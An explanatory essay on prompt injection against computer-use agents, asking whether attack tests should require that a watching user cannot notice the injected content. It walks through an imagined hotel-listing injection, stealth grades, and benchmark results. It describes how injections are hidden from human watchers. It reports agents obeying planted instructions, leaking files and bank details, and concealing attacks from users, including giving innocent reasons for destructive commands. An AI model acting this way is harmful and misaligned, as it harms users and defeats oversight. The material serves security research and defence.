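# Should tests of attacks on computer-use agents require that a watching user cannot see them?

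## Agents that read the screen and the person who may be watching

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a screen and operating a mouse, keyboard or touchscreen. If a user asks for a hotel in Lisbon for two nights, the agent might open a browser, search, compare prices, fill in the form and book a room. A browser agent does the same kind of work, but only inside a web browser. Both kinds of agent read a lot of text written by strangers, which can include instructions. Security researchers call it prompt injection when a third party plants instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

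Researchers test agents by planting such instructions and counting how often the agent obeys. They disagree about which planted instructions make a fair test. A person watching the screen could read many of them and stop the agent, so some researchers count an attack only if that person would not see or notice it. Whether this rule, called the perceptibility criterion, is a good one depends a great deal on what people do while an agent works.

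### How the loop runs

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents*, split such an agent into perception, "brain" and action: a part that captures the screen, a language model that decides, and software that clicks and types. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for running the company's Claude models this way, gives the order of events:

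1. The user states a task in words, and the software around the model passes it on.
2. The model replies with a request for an action: capture the screen, click at a pair of coordinates, type a phrase, scroll.
3. The software carries out the request and returns the result, often with a new screenshot.
4. The model picks the next action from what came back, and the cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting an action or the software reaches its limit on rounds.

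After the first step, nothing in the loop needs the user.

*SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks against web agents, writes one turn of the loop as aₜ = π(p, hₜ, xₜ), where p is the prompt (the system's standing instructions plus the user's task), hₜ is the history of earlier screenshots and actions, xₜ is the current screenshot, π is the model and aₜ is the next action. The weakness is that the user's words and the stranger's words both go into π, and the model has to determine which of them to treat as instructions.

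Some agents receive page code as well as screenshots. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives the model both screenshots and the accessibility tree, a machine-readable outline of a page's buttons, fields and text. SeeAct, the web agent that *MIRAGE* (2026) targets, chooses an action from the screenshot and then uses the page's HTML to locate the right button. An agent that reads code can pick up instructions that no screen displays. Visual prompt injection instead reaches the agent through the rendered screen, as readable text or altered pixels.

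The loop can also run faster than a watcher might expect, and on a display that nobody is viewing. Anthropic lets the model send several actions in one turn. Because one batch can complete a multistep task, Anthropic tells developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each action. Its reference setup runs the whole desktop on a virtual display inside a container. A person can open a window to view that display, but it doesn't have to appear on any monitor.

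### A planted notice in a hotel listing

Suppose the agent looking for a room in Lisbon opens a listing whose owner has added a line to the description telling booking assistants to add the breakfast package, which the user never asked for. The next screenshot contains that line along with the photos, price and reviews. If the model treats the line as part of the description, it fills in the dates next, but if it treats the line as an order, it clicks the breakfast box. The screenshot after that click shows a ticked box that looks like any other, and the agent goes on to pay.

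The owner's line is the injected content, which means anything an attacker puts on the page or screen, such as text, an image, a pop-up or an overlay. An evaluator who ran the booking a hundred times and got an unwanted breakfast in thirty of them would report an attack success rate of 30 per cent. Another evaluator might count every run in which the agent ticked the box, whether or not the breakfast was paid for, so readers need to know what counted as a success to interpret the figure.

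The evaluator also has to state a threat model, which specifies what the attacker controls, knows, and wants, and who might intervene. The hotel owner controls one listing, knows nothing about the user's request, and wants to sell breakfasts. This is a black-box attack because the owner has no access to the model's weights or gradients (the gradients show how a small change to the input would shift the output). With that access, it would be a white-box attack. The last part of the threat model is the observer assumption, which covers whether a person is watching, what that person sees, and whether they can step in. Some products settle part of this assumption with a watch mode, which pauses the agent on certain sites unless the user keeps its tab in view.

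Anthropic warns that instructions on webpages or inside images may override the user's own. It has trained its models to resist these instructions, and it also runs classifiers on screenshots. When a classifier detects a possible injection, it steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Developers can ask Anthropic to turn the classifiers off, and Anthropic gives the example of a deployment with no human in the loop. Some unwatched sessions may therefore run without this check.

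### Three grades of stealth

Writers use "stealthy", "hidden" and "invisible" loosely for at least three different situations. The same breakfast notice can appear in each.

| Grade | What it means | The breakfast notice in this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible | A person cannot see the injected content under stated viewing conditions, even when looking for it | The owner alters the pixels of the room photo so slightly that a guest who studies it sees only a room |
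| Inconspicuous | A person could see it but is unlikely to notice it during normal use | The line sits in small grey type between the cancellation terms and the tax number |
| Plausible | A person sees it and takes it for an ordinary part of the page | A tidy box beside the price recommends breakfast and mentions that booking assistants should select it |

A red banner across the whole page ordering all AI agents to buy breakfast belongs to none of these grades. It is simply visible.

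Each grade needs a different test. To check that a notice is imperceptible, an evaluator can ask people to look for it. To check that a notice is inconspicuous, the evaluator has to give participants some other task, because people who search will find small grey type. For a plausible notice, the evaluator has to find out what people took it for, and whether they saw it doesn't matter. The grades can also overlap. The grey line among the cancellation terms is hard to spot and would look like fine print to anyone who did spot it.

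Image-recognition researchers had a similar argument earlier. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attacks on machine-learning systems by what the attacker may submit. Under their strictest rule, a human must be unable to tell the altered input from the original. A looser rule requires only that the input look real to a human, and the loosest sets no limit. "Imperceptible" is close to the strictest rule and "plausible" to the looser one. "Inconspicuous" has no matching category, though they noted that whether people detect a change depends on how much time they have and whether they are motivated to look. They also looked for a real product whose attackers would need changes that no human could detect, and found no compelling case. They wrote before anyone was selling agents that operate a browser, so their result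 is a reason to ask for such a case now, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, a security disclosure from the browser company Brave, describes faint light-blue text on a yellow background that the AI assistant in the Comet browser read from a screenshot. The disclosure is loose about how visible the text was, calling it "nearly-invisible", "hard to see" and "imperceptible to human users" within a few lines. These are different claims, and only a test with people could decide between them. The disclosure also reports that another browser, Fellou, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed instructions in plainly visible page text.

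### What the model receives and what the person looks at

An attack can affect the agent without a watching person noticing it because the two take in a screen differently. The model receives each pixel as red, green and blue values, so a shift of one or two steps out of 255 changes its input, even though a person usually can't see the difference. The model also receives the whole screenshot at once, so it can read text in a corner. A person sees sharply only in a small patch at the centre of gaze and looks at only a few places that matter for the task.

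Older work on browser security shows how much people overlook. Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, cites an eye-tracking study in which most users did not even look for the lock icon, which browser makers had put there to show users that a connection was secure. In other studies she cites, some users had never noticed the icon. She adds that people pay less attention to a thing the more often they see it, which makes it risky to rely on users to spot an odd line on the fortieth hotel page.

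The model's copy of the screen is not perfect either. According to *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), the browser first computes the page's raw pixels, the monitor's colour profile then shifts them, and the agent resizes the resulting screenshot to suit the model. The same page therefore produces somewhat different pixel values on different monitors. Anthropic requires developers to shrink screenshots that exceed its size limits, and its sample code reduces each side of a 1512 by 982 pixel screenshot to about 88 per cent of its original length. Shrinking can make small type illegible to the model even when a person can read it easily, and Anthropic supplies a zoom action to recover it. A person can therefore see a notice that the agent misses, as well as the reverse.

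The person may also be looking at something other than the agent's screen, such as a log of its steps, and a notice planted on a page does not alert someone who is reading the log. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent whose interface shows a written log next to a live view of the agent's browser. When one participant was ordering a pizza, the log listed three items as added to the cart and the participant believed it, but only two had been added in the browser.

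### What has to happen before a watcher stops an attack

For the user to stop the unwanted breakfast, all of the following must happen:

1. The user is watching while the agent works.
2. The notice is in view on whatever the user is watching.
3. The user notices it.
4. The user recognises it as a threat and not as hotel marketing.
5. The user intervenes before the agent pays.

Cranor describes a similar chain for security warnings, in which the user must notice the warning, keep paying attention to it, understand it and know what to do about it. Those warnings are designed to catch the user's attention, but an attacker who cares about stealth designs a message to escape the notice of anyone watching the agent.

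Each condition can fail separately. Eight of the twelve participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said they wanted to leave the agent running and do other things. This is a stated wish, not measured behaviour, but it suggests they would not watch constantly. People who are paying attention can also fail to recognise a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent that sometimes introduced faults. Participants readily identified faulty work when a check visibly failed, but often missed faults without such a signal while remaining confident in their judgement. Reviewing code differs from watching a browser, so the result carries over only loosely, but a planted notice also comes with no failing check.

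In symbols, with W for watching, V for in view, N for noticing, R for recognising and I for intervening in time, the chance that the watcher stops the attack is

P(stop) = P(W) × P(V | W) × P(N | W, V) × P(R | W, V, N) × P(I | W, V, N, R),

where each factor assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Five factors of 0.8 multiply to about 0.33, so a user who is fairly reliable at every stage still lets two attacks in three through. (The 0.8 is invented; nobody should read it as an estimate.)

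In the formula, an imperceptible notice sets the chance that the user notices it to zero, an inconspicuous one lowers that chance, and a plausible one lowers the chance that the user recognizes the attack. None of them changes how often the user watches. If users watch one session in ten, they miss even the red banner in at least nine sessions out of ten, so perfect hiding can help the attacker in at most one session in ten. If users nearly always watch and react quickly, the attack may work only if it is hidden.

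A user who comes back later and finds breakfast on the receipt has not stopped anything in this sense. The user can get the breakfast refunded but cannot recall a file that the agent has already sent to a stranger.

### The two positions

One argument for counting an attack only if a watching person would miss it is that a visible attack is unrealistic, because somebody would see it and stop it. Wang and colleagues make invisibility to regular users one of the attacker's two goals, reasoning that users who noticed the changes could report the problem or avoid the page. This argument holds to some extent even if nobody watches agents at work, because ordinary visitors to the hotel site could also complain about the red banner, and the site might remove it before many agents arrived.

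The opposing view is that people give a task to an agent so that they can stop watching it. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, concede that humans can typically detect their attacks easily, but they assume that the user delegates the task and does not supervise it further. On this view, requiring that a watching user cannot see the attacks excludes the ones that are easiest to mount, so an agent could pass the test and still be vulnerable to a line of ordinary, visible text.

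Gilmer and colleagues encountered the same disagreement with voice assistants, where an attacker might disguise a spoken command inside a television advertisement. They pointed out that the disguise is useful only if a person is in the room listening and the device does not confirm the command aloud. Otherwise, the attacker arguably has no reason to care how suspicious the audio sounds.

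## What existing evaluations assume about who is watching

Tests of computer-use agents divide over the same point as the disguised television advertisement. Anyone who publishes an attack success rate has also decided what a person would have done about the attack, often without writing the decision down. Suppose the agent obeys an injection with probability A when nobody interferes. The attack then does its harm with probability

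H = A × (1 − P(stop)),

where P(stop) is the watcher's chance of stopping an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. An evaluator who assumes that nobody is watching sets P(stop) to zero and reports A. An evaluator who refuses to count visible attacks treats P(stop) as one for everything a person could see. Both values are extremes.

In most published tests, the person watches the screen, reads the agent's report at the end of the task, or is absent. One benchmark adds a person who does nothing until the agent asks for permission.

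### A person at the screen

Wang and colleagues' pixel attack, *EnvInjection* (also published as *WebInject*), assumes a viewer because it has to stay invisible to a site's regular users. Many other attacks only imply one. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2025) reports that most earlier attacks on agents either kept an altered image looking like the original or put text where a page's visitors could not see it.

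Attack designers may hide text for reasons unrelated to the agent's user. They may want to keep it from the site's moderators, or they may put it in the page code simply because the agent reads page code. When a paper doesn't explain why the text was hidden, its success rate still applies to unwatched sessions, because hidden text is no harder for the agent to read when the user is away. But the reader doesn't learn whether plainly visible text would have worked just as well.

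### Nobody watching

Zhang and colleagues reject the convention of hiding attacks from users. They consider it "not essential" whether people could see or recognise an attack if the agent is meant to work with little or no supervision. They also argue that an experienced person can finish a task by ignoring a dubious pop-up, so an agent that takes over the task should be able to do the same. On that view, a visible attack is a good test because the agent can be held to a human standard.

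They drew pop-ups into the screenshots of agents working through 50 easy desktop tasks from OSWorld and 72 easy web tasks from VisualWebArena. Each pop-up had a few words to attract the agent's attention, an instruction to click, and a label resembling a button. Some agents received only the screenshot. Others, called Set-of-Mark agents, also received the accessibility tree, which included a matching description of the pop-up, and numbered tags on clickable elements.

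The attack success rate in this study is the share of steps with a pop-up on screen in which the agent clicked it. The rate averaged 86 per cent across five models from 2024. It was 80 to 100 per cent for screenshot agents on OSWorld and 62 to 78 per cent for Set-of-Mark agents on VisualWebArena. The experimenters discarded each click and let the agent carry on, so these figures don't measure damage.

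The attacker was also unusually well informed. By default, the pop-up showed a summary of the user's request, which an advertiser or hotel owner would rarely know. The researchers therefore also tried replacing the summary with either a language model's guess at the request, based on the screen's contents, or a generic virus warning.

| Text that attracts the agent | OSWorld, screenshot only | OSWorld, Set-of-Mark | VisualWebArena, Set-of-Mark |
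|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the user's real request | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Request guessed from the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| Generic virus warning | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |

Anyone who cites the 86 per cent as proof that visible attacks are easy should also cite the 8 per cent. Not knowing the user's request generally reduced the attacker's success more than disclosing what the pop-up was. Agents still clicked in 57 to 78 per cent of steps when the researchers replaced the button label with the word "advertisement".

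A person reading the agent's log could have caught most of these clicks, but probably not all. Zhang and colleagues examined the agents' written reasoning in 50 successful attacks on each type of OSWorld agent. Screenshot agents named the pop-up's click target in 88 per cent of cases, and Set-of-Mark agents in 90 per cent. In some other cases, the agent described a sensible next step and then clicked where the pop-up had directed it. The paper ends by advising users to oversee agents carefully, although its threat model leaves out a person doing so.

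Cao and colleagues also assume that nobody is watching, since their user delegates the task "without any further supervision", and they test attacks that would do actual harm. *VPI-Bench* has 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. The user asks for something ordinary, such as the cheapest glasses, a hotel in New York, a summary of the news or replies to messages. The injected content appears as a pop-up advertisement on the shopping, travel and news sites, as a chat message in Messenger, and as an email in the inbox. The attacker uses it to direct the agent to do something the user never requested, such as uploading a private file, copying bank details into a form, or deleting documents. Nearly 72 per cent of the cases need access to the computer itself, and the rest involve only the browser.

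Cao and colleagues report how often the agent began the malicious task (the attempted rate) and how often it finished (the success rate). Three language models read the log of each run and voted on whether the agent had begun the task and whether it had finished. Their majority vote matched human labels 98 per cent of the time on attempts and 95 per cent on completions.

| Platform | Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use (attempted / success) | Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use (attempted / success) | Six browser agents, range (attempted / success) |
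|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 47.8% / 31.7% | 5.6% / 4.4% | 100% / 74–100% |
| Booking.com | 59.4% / 36.7% | 17.8% / 12.2% | 98–100% / 75–98% |
| BBC News | 19.4% / 16.7% | 1.1% / 0% | 95–100% / 49–97% |
| Messenger | 59.0% / 46.2% | 53.9% / 51.3% | 23–87% / 17–77% |
| Email | 38.5% / 37.2% | 46.2% / 44.9% | 42–57% / 30–50% |

Differences between the tests make it hard to tell whether browser agents are more vulnerable than computer-use agents. The two kinds faced different cases, and the computer-use agents ran on Anthropic's framework with its built-in defences, while the browser agents ran on an open-source framework without them. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was tested as both, completed every attack on Amazon as a browser agent and 32 per cent as a computer-use agent. On Messenger, it completed 17 per cent as a browser agent and 46 per cent as a computer-use agent.

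Cao and colleagues placed some injections in the first email of the inbox and others in the last. The late ones still worked, so a user who checked on the agent only at the start could have seen nothing wrong. Cao and colleagues also found that how well an attack fits the task matters a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 97 per cent of the email attacks when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but only 17 per cent when the user had asked for a summary. They suspect that the BBC pop-ups did poorly against the computer-use agents partly because such pop-ups are out of place on that site. If so, the attacks that agents obey most readily may also be those that would look least odd to a person, but *VPI-Bench* had no human participants and can't confirm this. The concession that people can easily detect these attacks is therefore a believable judgement rather than a measurement.

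The limitations appendix of *VPI-Bench* grants that in practice "users may see the malicious emails/messages/pop-ups and intervene", and it calls for research on hiding malicious prompts from users while keeping them legible to agents that read screenshots. This is close to the case for the perceptibility criterion, though *VPI-Bench* is the benchmark that most clearly lacks one. Its lack of supervision is best read as a simplifying assumption about users, because Cao and colleagues offer no evidence on how often people look at the screen.

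### A person who answers when asked

In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) also use plainly visible text, planted in forum posts, chat messages and shared documents. They let the attacker write only where a site normally accepts text from strangers, and they avoid pop-ups because most attackers can't redesign someone else's page. Their threat model covers what the attacker can change and know, but not whether anyone is looking at the screen.

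In Liao and colleagues' tests, the user's role comes from Operator, an OpenAI agent that asks the user to approve critical actions and stops when a separate safety check detects a possible injection. In the standard version, they counted an attack as failed if the safety check fired or if Operator asked for approval while carrying out the attack, as though the user always refused. In the other version, Operator always had permission to proceed, "simulating inattentive supervision".

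The benchmark pairs 9 user tasks with 24 harmful goals in 4 wordings each, which gives 864 cases. The main tests start the agent on the page that contains the injection, and an attack counts as successful if it works in any of three runs. Operator's attack success rate was 7.6 per cent with the vigilant user and 30.9 per cent with the inattentive one. Changing only the assumption about the user thus made the agent about four times as vulnerable. In a smaller test on 50 high-risk tasks, where the agent had to find the page itself, the rates were 10 and 42 per cent. The safety check stopped 30 of those 50 attacks and a request for permission stopped 3.

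The person in this set-up doesn't have to notice anything on the page, because the agent asks them for permission. The request concerns the action, not the text that prompted it, so it could appear even if the text were invisible, though hidden text might also escape the safety check. For a user who only answers such requests, the visibility of the injected content has little effect on whether the attack succeeds. It matters far more whether the user reads the request before approving it, and the 7.6 per cent figure depends on the user never making a mistake.

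### A person who reads the final answer

Other evaluators assume a user who comes back when the work is done. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) assume that "users tend to observe only an agent's final response". A user could open the log of the agent's actions, but they consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. They argue for this premise but do not measure it.

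The paper reports a public competition run by Gray Swan AI, a security company. Over three weeks 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Developers had a hand in the test: Anthropic proposed the competition, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute worked on the scenarios. (Anthropic has also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, in its own evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5.)

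Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call software tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved computer-use agents. The computer-use agents worked in simple web interfaces for moderating content, making bookings and approving requests, and the attacker's text went into a sidebar, an advertisement or another spot that an outsider might control. Participants saw the whole conversation before the injection and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

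A successful attack normally had to pass two judges:

1. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, such as opening a particular address or clicking a particular button.
2. A language model scored the agent's last turn from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7 on each. Under the published example of a concealment criterion, an answer fails if the agent warns of suspicious text, questions the instruction or asks for confirmation.

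The rule has exceptions. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, two used only the language model, and seven used only the program. In those seven, an attack could still count even if the agent's answer revealed it.

The organisers cut the attacker's text out of the transcript before the language model judged it, so how the text looked on the page had no effect on the score. The red banner that orders every AI agent to buy breakfast passes as an attack if the agent ticks the box and reports only that it has booked a room in Lisbon. The room photo with imperceptibly altered pixels fails if the agent adds breakfast and tells the user that it did so because of a strange instruction in a picture. A person watching the screen would have a good chance of noticing the banner but could not see the altered pixels. A person who reads only the answer would learn about the instruction in the photo but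 not the banner.

Keeping signs of the attack out of the agent's answer can make the page more conspicuous, because the attacker may need to add text telling the agent what to leave out. Many participants wrote such text. Almost 29,000 attempts dictated the wording of the agent's answer, and 3.9 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 3.2 per cent of all attempts. Attempts that encoded or styled the text so that a casual reader would miss it succeeded 3.4 per cent of the time. These differences are too small to rely on, because a language model sorted the attempts into strategies and most attempts used several at once. Still, the results suggest that hiding text from people gave no great advantage in a contest that did not require it.

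This contest also counts it as "concealment" when an agent reports an action but gives an innocent reason for it. In the published example for a coding scenario, an agent can score well by telling the user that it ran a cleanup step recommended by the project, when the command was destructive. This resembles the grade called plausible more than the one called imperceptible, though here the grade would apply to the agent's answer rather than the page.

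Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They averaged 3.1 per cent in computer-use scenarios, compared with 4.8 per cent in tool use and 2.5 per cent in coding. In computer use, the rate was 16.2 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5. These rates can't be compared with those in *VPI-Bench*, because the denominator includes every failed draft that a participant tried.

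The competition allows an estimate of how much the assumed reader matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues give 53 per cent as its rate for passing both judges. Multiplying the two figures gives the overall rate of 8.5 per cent, so the 53 per cent appears to be a share of the harmful actions. For Claude Opus 4.5 the corresponding share is 24 per cent. If nobody read the answer, Gemini's overall rate would roughly double and Opus's would roughly quadruple, to around 2 per cent. Opus would still be safer, but Gemini's rate would be about eight times as high as Opus's, down from about seventeen times.

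### How newer models handle visible text

Developers have since replaced most of the models behind these figures. Liao and colleagues kept adding models to their 50-task test until early 2026, and the attack success rate did not fall steadily. It was 50 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 83 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 50 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed safer partly because it was not competent enough to carry out the attack, and often failed to find the page with the injection or to finish the malicious task. In the 25 tasks where the attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed, the model recognised the injection and kept to what the user had asked. The tasks were chosen because they had worked best against earlier agents, so the rates are probably higher than a random sample of the benchmark would give.

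Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, tested more recent models while building a defence. They adapted 65 *RedTeamCUA* tasks and removed hints, such as local web addresses, from which the agent could tell it was in a test. Without the new defence, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the injection in 38.5 per cent of the tasks on a single try, and Qwen3.8-27B followed it at least once in three tries in 46.2 per cent. On 42 tasks adapted from WASP, an older benchmark for web agents, the rates were 7.1 and 4.8 per cent. Because the tasks were changed, these rates are not directly comparable with the original benchmarks' results.

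They also tried ten tasks they considered hard on two Claude models, with Anthropic's default safety classifiers switched on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed all ten of the user's tasks. Two of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model with a true failure rate of one in four would still resist all ten attacks about one time in eighteen.

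Seip and colleagues want the user involved only at the start: "Human interaction is only required for proper task specification in the beginning". They expect that users who face one confirmation after another will start approving without checking. This reason doesn't depend on whether people can see injected text.

Both attacks that worked on Claude Sonnet 5 were phishing emails from an address resembling a colleague's, and the agent sent the impersonator a sales report. Nothing in those emails was hidden. A watching user would have seen a routine request from a familiar name, and would have had to read the sender's address closely to catch the attack. An evaluation would include these two cases only if it accepted plausible content as well as imperceptible content.

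## Finding out whether users watch agent sessions

Some evaluators assumed that the user was watching and others that the user was absent, but none of them measured how often people watch an agent. Product documents answer part of the question by stating what a user can or must do while the agent works. Anthropic has published usage data on its coding agent, and two research groups have interviewed developers about how they supervise theirs. These sources need to be kept separate, because a product can require people to watch on a few sites without this showing what they do on others, and people who say they step in when an agent goes wrong may be at the screen only some of the time.

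### How watch mode works

OpenAI has tried to make people watch. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), an agent's mistakes can cost more on certain websites. In an email account, for example, it might share sensitive information by accident. On those sites, watch mode works as follows:

1. The agent opens a site that OpenAI treats as sensitive, and the user gets a warning.
2. The agent carries on for as long as the user stays active and keeps the page open.
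3. If the user becomes inactive or goes to another page, the agent pauses.
4. When the user comes back, they can resume the run.

OpenAI's examples of sensitive sites and its rules for pausing changed from product to product. When OpenAI introduced Operator, it named email and financial services. In Operator's successor, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), watch mode started once the agent was in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run. The agent paused if the user left the ChatGPT conversation. For the Atlas browser, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) mentions only "specific sensitive sites such as financial institutions". Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, added that the user had to keep the tab active or the agent would pause.

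These rules establish that somebody is present, but not that they are looking. A user who occasionally nudges the mouse while reading a phone would probably pass. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, compared the feature to a car that makes the driver keep both hands on the wheel, but a driver can do that without watching the road.

The mode also has to switch on, and it did not seem to when Willison tried Atlas on GitHub and an online banking site the day after its launch. The agent kept navigating after he moved to another application. This was one person's quick trial of a new product, but an evaluator who assumed that a user would be watching on every banking site would have been wrong about that one.

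OpenAI makes a modest claim for watch mode as a defence. In the Operator document, it groups watch mode with the measures against the agent's own mistakes and describes those measures as "speed bumps for potential attackers". By the time of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also listed watch mode as a protection against prompt injection.

### Complaints about having to watch

Reviewers disliked the idea that users should supervise the agent. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, published a day before Stuckey's fuller account, Willison wrote that the main defence against prompt injection seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch what agent mode is doing at all times". He found watching dull and compared the agent to someone using a mouse for the first time.

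According to the news site Futurism, following OpenAI's advice to monitor the agent would mean watching for ten minutes while it put three items in an Amazon cart, or for 16 minutes while it looked for flights. Someone who watches for ten minutes has probably saved no time over filling the cart by hand. Futurism had made a similar complaint about Operator, comparing the task of monitoring it to supervising a grandparent on Facebook, and had asked how useful such a product could be.

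mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), a security commentator's reply to Willison's post, raises a different objection. The commentator agrees that some actions should be impossible without a human, but thinks that applying this requirement to whole domains is too broad. The commentator expects that users who must watch everything an agent does on GitHub will tire of it and become complacent, so they could be at the screen but no longer paying attention.

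These opinions about a product don't show what users did, but they make it hard to believe that many people would voluntarily watch every session.

### Products designed for an absent user

OpenAI required users to watch its agent on some sites, but it also sold the same agent as something to leave running. Its help page *ChatGPT agent* describes both watch mode and a clock icon that made a task repeat daily, weekly or monthly. The page doesn't explain how the two features worked together. According to OpenAI's description of watch mode, a weekly task that opened the user's inbox overnight should have stopped there and waited until morning.

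OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent, and has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and deprecated Atlas. It now directs people with longer tasks to ChatGPT Work, whose cloud browser runs on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a task can continue after the user leaves the conversation, closes the computer or turns off the phone, but it pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

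OpenAI at first limited the cloud browser to public websites. The browser now works on signed-in sites too, and OpenAI's suggested tasks include comparing plans in a utility account and reconciling invoices. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer couldn't get it to work in Safari on a Mac, but on an iPhone it signed in to two sites and retrieved the data he wanted.

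So an agent can now work inside somebody's account while that person's computer is off. The user's remaining points of contact are requests:

- **New websites.** By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a site for the first time. Users can instead let it check the address and ask only if something seems unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against.
- **Sign-ins.** The agent pauses while the user enters a password, which the model doesn't see. Later tasks can reuse the session until it expires.
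- **Consequential actions.** ChatGPT is supposed to ask in the chat before an action that is hard to reverse or creates a commitment, such as a booking or a payment.

The help page doesn't mention watch mode. OpenAI may still use it elsewhere in ChatGPT, but an evaluator can't assume the cloud browser has it.

In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent, the earlier product, asked for confirmation before 91 per cent of the actions that required it. For financial transactions, high-stakes messages and changes to permissions, it asked 99.9 or 100 per cent of the time. OpenAI ran these tests to see whether confirmations would catch the agent's own mistakes, so the figures don't measure how often an agent would ask while following an attacker's instructions.

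OpenAI also still offers a way to watch. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the user and ChatGPT can see the same page, and the user can follow the work and annotate it, whereas the cloud browser continues delegated tasks in the background. Users of the current product can therefore choose either browser, but the documents don't show how many choose each.

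### Usage data from a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's models. Its most detailed figures come from Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. By default, each action needs the user's approval, but the user can switch on full auto-approval.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
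| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn here runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. People who approve everything in advance interrupt more often, which may seem contradictory. Anthropic's explanation is that they have changed how they supervise. A new user who approves each action can object at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and has to interrupt it to change what it is doing.

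A rough calculation shows how much of the rise this switch could explain. Suppose that users at every level interrupt the same share x of auto-approved turns and the same share y of other turns, and that auto-approval covers 20 and 40 per cent of turns as well as sessions. Then

0.2x + 0.8y = 5%

0.4x + 0.6y = 9%,

which gives x = 21% and y = 1%. A gap that wide is possible, but it seems more likely that experienced users also interrupt more readily in either mode. Anthropic suggests something similar, namely that they may have better instincts for when the agent needs help.

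Anthropic reasonably concludes that experienced users are not necessarily giving up oversight, but oversight in this sense is weaker than watching. An interruption shows that a user was present at that moment, not that they had been watching until then. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user could notice after being away. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. None of the five leading reasons concerned a suspected attack.

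Turns without an interruption are even harder to interpret, because a user who watches closely and is satisfied leaves the same record as one who has walked away. Turn length gives a hint. The median is about 45 seconds, which most people could watch in full. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and probably few people watch for that long.

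Anthropic also looked at tool calls (single actions such as running a command) made through its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. It found signs of human involvement in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. The company thinks approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. These figures are based on classifications by Claude, and "involvement" can mean much less than having a person at the screen. Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review the work later.

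Approval prompts don't guarantee attention either. Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts and that over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls approval fatigue. The 93 per cent figure doesn't prove fatigue, because careful users would also accept most prompts if most proposed actions were harmless. To measure fatigue, somebody would have to check whether users still approve prompts when the proposed action is harmful.

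Anthropic responded with auto mode, which hands most of these decisions to a classifier. Auto mode asks the user only after the classifier has refused three actions in a row or 20 in total. In sessions with no way to ask, it ends the process instead. Anthropic intends auto mode for people who would otherwise skip the prompts, and warns that it doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier let through 17 per cent of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

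All the Claude Code figures are about programming, and Anthropic cautions that its strongest findings may not carry over to other products or domains.

### What developers say they do

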